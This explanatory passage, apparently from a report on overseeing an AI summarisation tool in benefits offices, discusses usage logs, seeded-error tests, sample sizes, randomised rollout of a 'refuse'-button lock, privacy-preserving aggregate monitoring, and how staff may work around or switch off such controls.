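Even a good trial covers only a few offices for a few weeks. After release, usage logs can reveal signs of misuse in every office, such as refusals made without opening the file or bulk searches at night. But the logs can't show overreliance directly, because they don't record which summaries were wrong.

The office can fill part of this gap by having an experienced colleague re-read a random sample of closed files. If the colleague finds no wrongful refusals in 200 files, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Successful appeals also reveal errors, but they arrive months later and leave out everyone who gave up.

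It is hard to tell from ordinary cases whether a fix worked. Suppose the lock on the "refuse" button raises the share of omissions that caseworkers catch from 70% to 80%. If 2% of files have an omission, the share of files with an uncaught omission falls from 0.6% to 0.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers would have to re-read about 19,500 files from before the fix and as many from after it. With planted omissions, they would need only about 290 files in each period, or somewhat more to allow for differences between caseworkers.

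Some of the improvement in a simple before-and-after comparison may also have happened without the fix. The laboratory may have updated the model in the same month, or the firm may have acted after an unusually bad quarter, when results were likely to improve anyway. Introducing the lock in randomly chosen offices first gives a better test. If their catch rate rises from 60% to 80% while the rate in the other offices rises from 62% to 70%, the lock probably accounts for about 12 of the 20 points. Regulators can rarely do this in a safety recall, because every car needs the remedy at once, so they have to compare crash rates before and after, as with the Autopilot recall.

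Monitoring reduces the privacy of claimants and of staff, whose every click the log may record. The developer can avoid much of this by having the software count events inside the office and send only totals, such as the share of refusals made without opening the file. Even a total can identify someone in a small office, so the software should withhold figures for groups of fewer than, say, ten people. A car can likewise analyse video of its driver internally and transmit only the number of alerts. However, totals cover only what the developer thought to count in advance, and may not reveal a new kind of misuse. An occasional detailed review, with the consent of the office and its staff, would help detect it.

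People also adapt to new controls. If caseworkers get round the lock by opening each document for only a second, the log will still show full compliance. A change in the pattern is a better warning sign, such as the typical time a document stays open falling from forty seconds to two while the number of documents opened stays the same. Managers make such workarounds more likely if they use the logs to discipline individuals, because staff then have a reason to produce good figures.

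Operators may also switch off a control that annoys them. McNamara (2026), in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped*, reports that Euro NCAP now regards irritating driver assistance as a problem. If the lock raises the catch rate by 12 points where it is on, but a quarter of offices turn it off, the average gain is 9 points. The firm should repeat the seeded-error test after three months and again after a year, because the control may never do better than in its first week.
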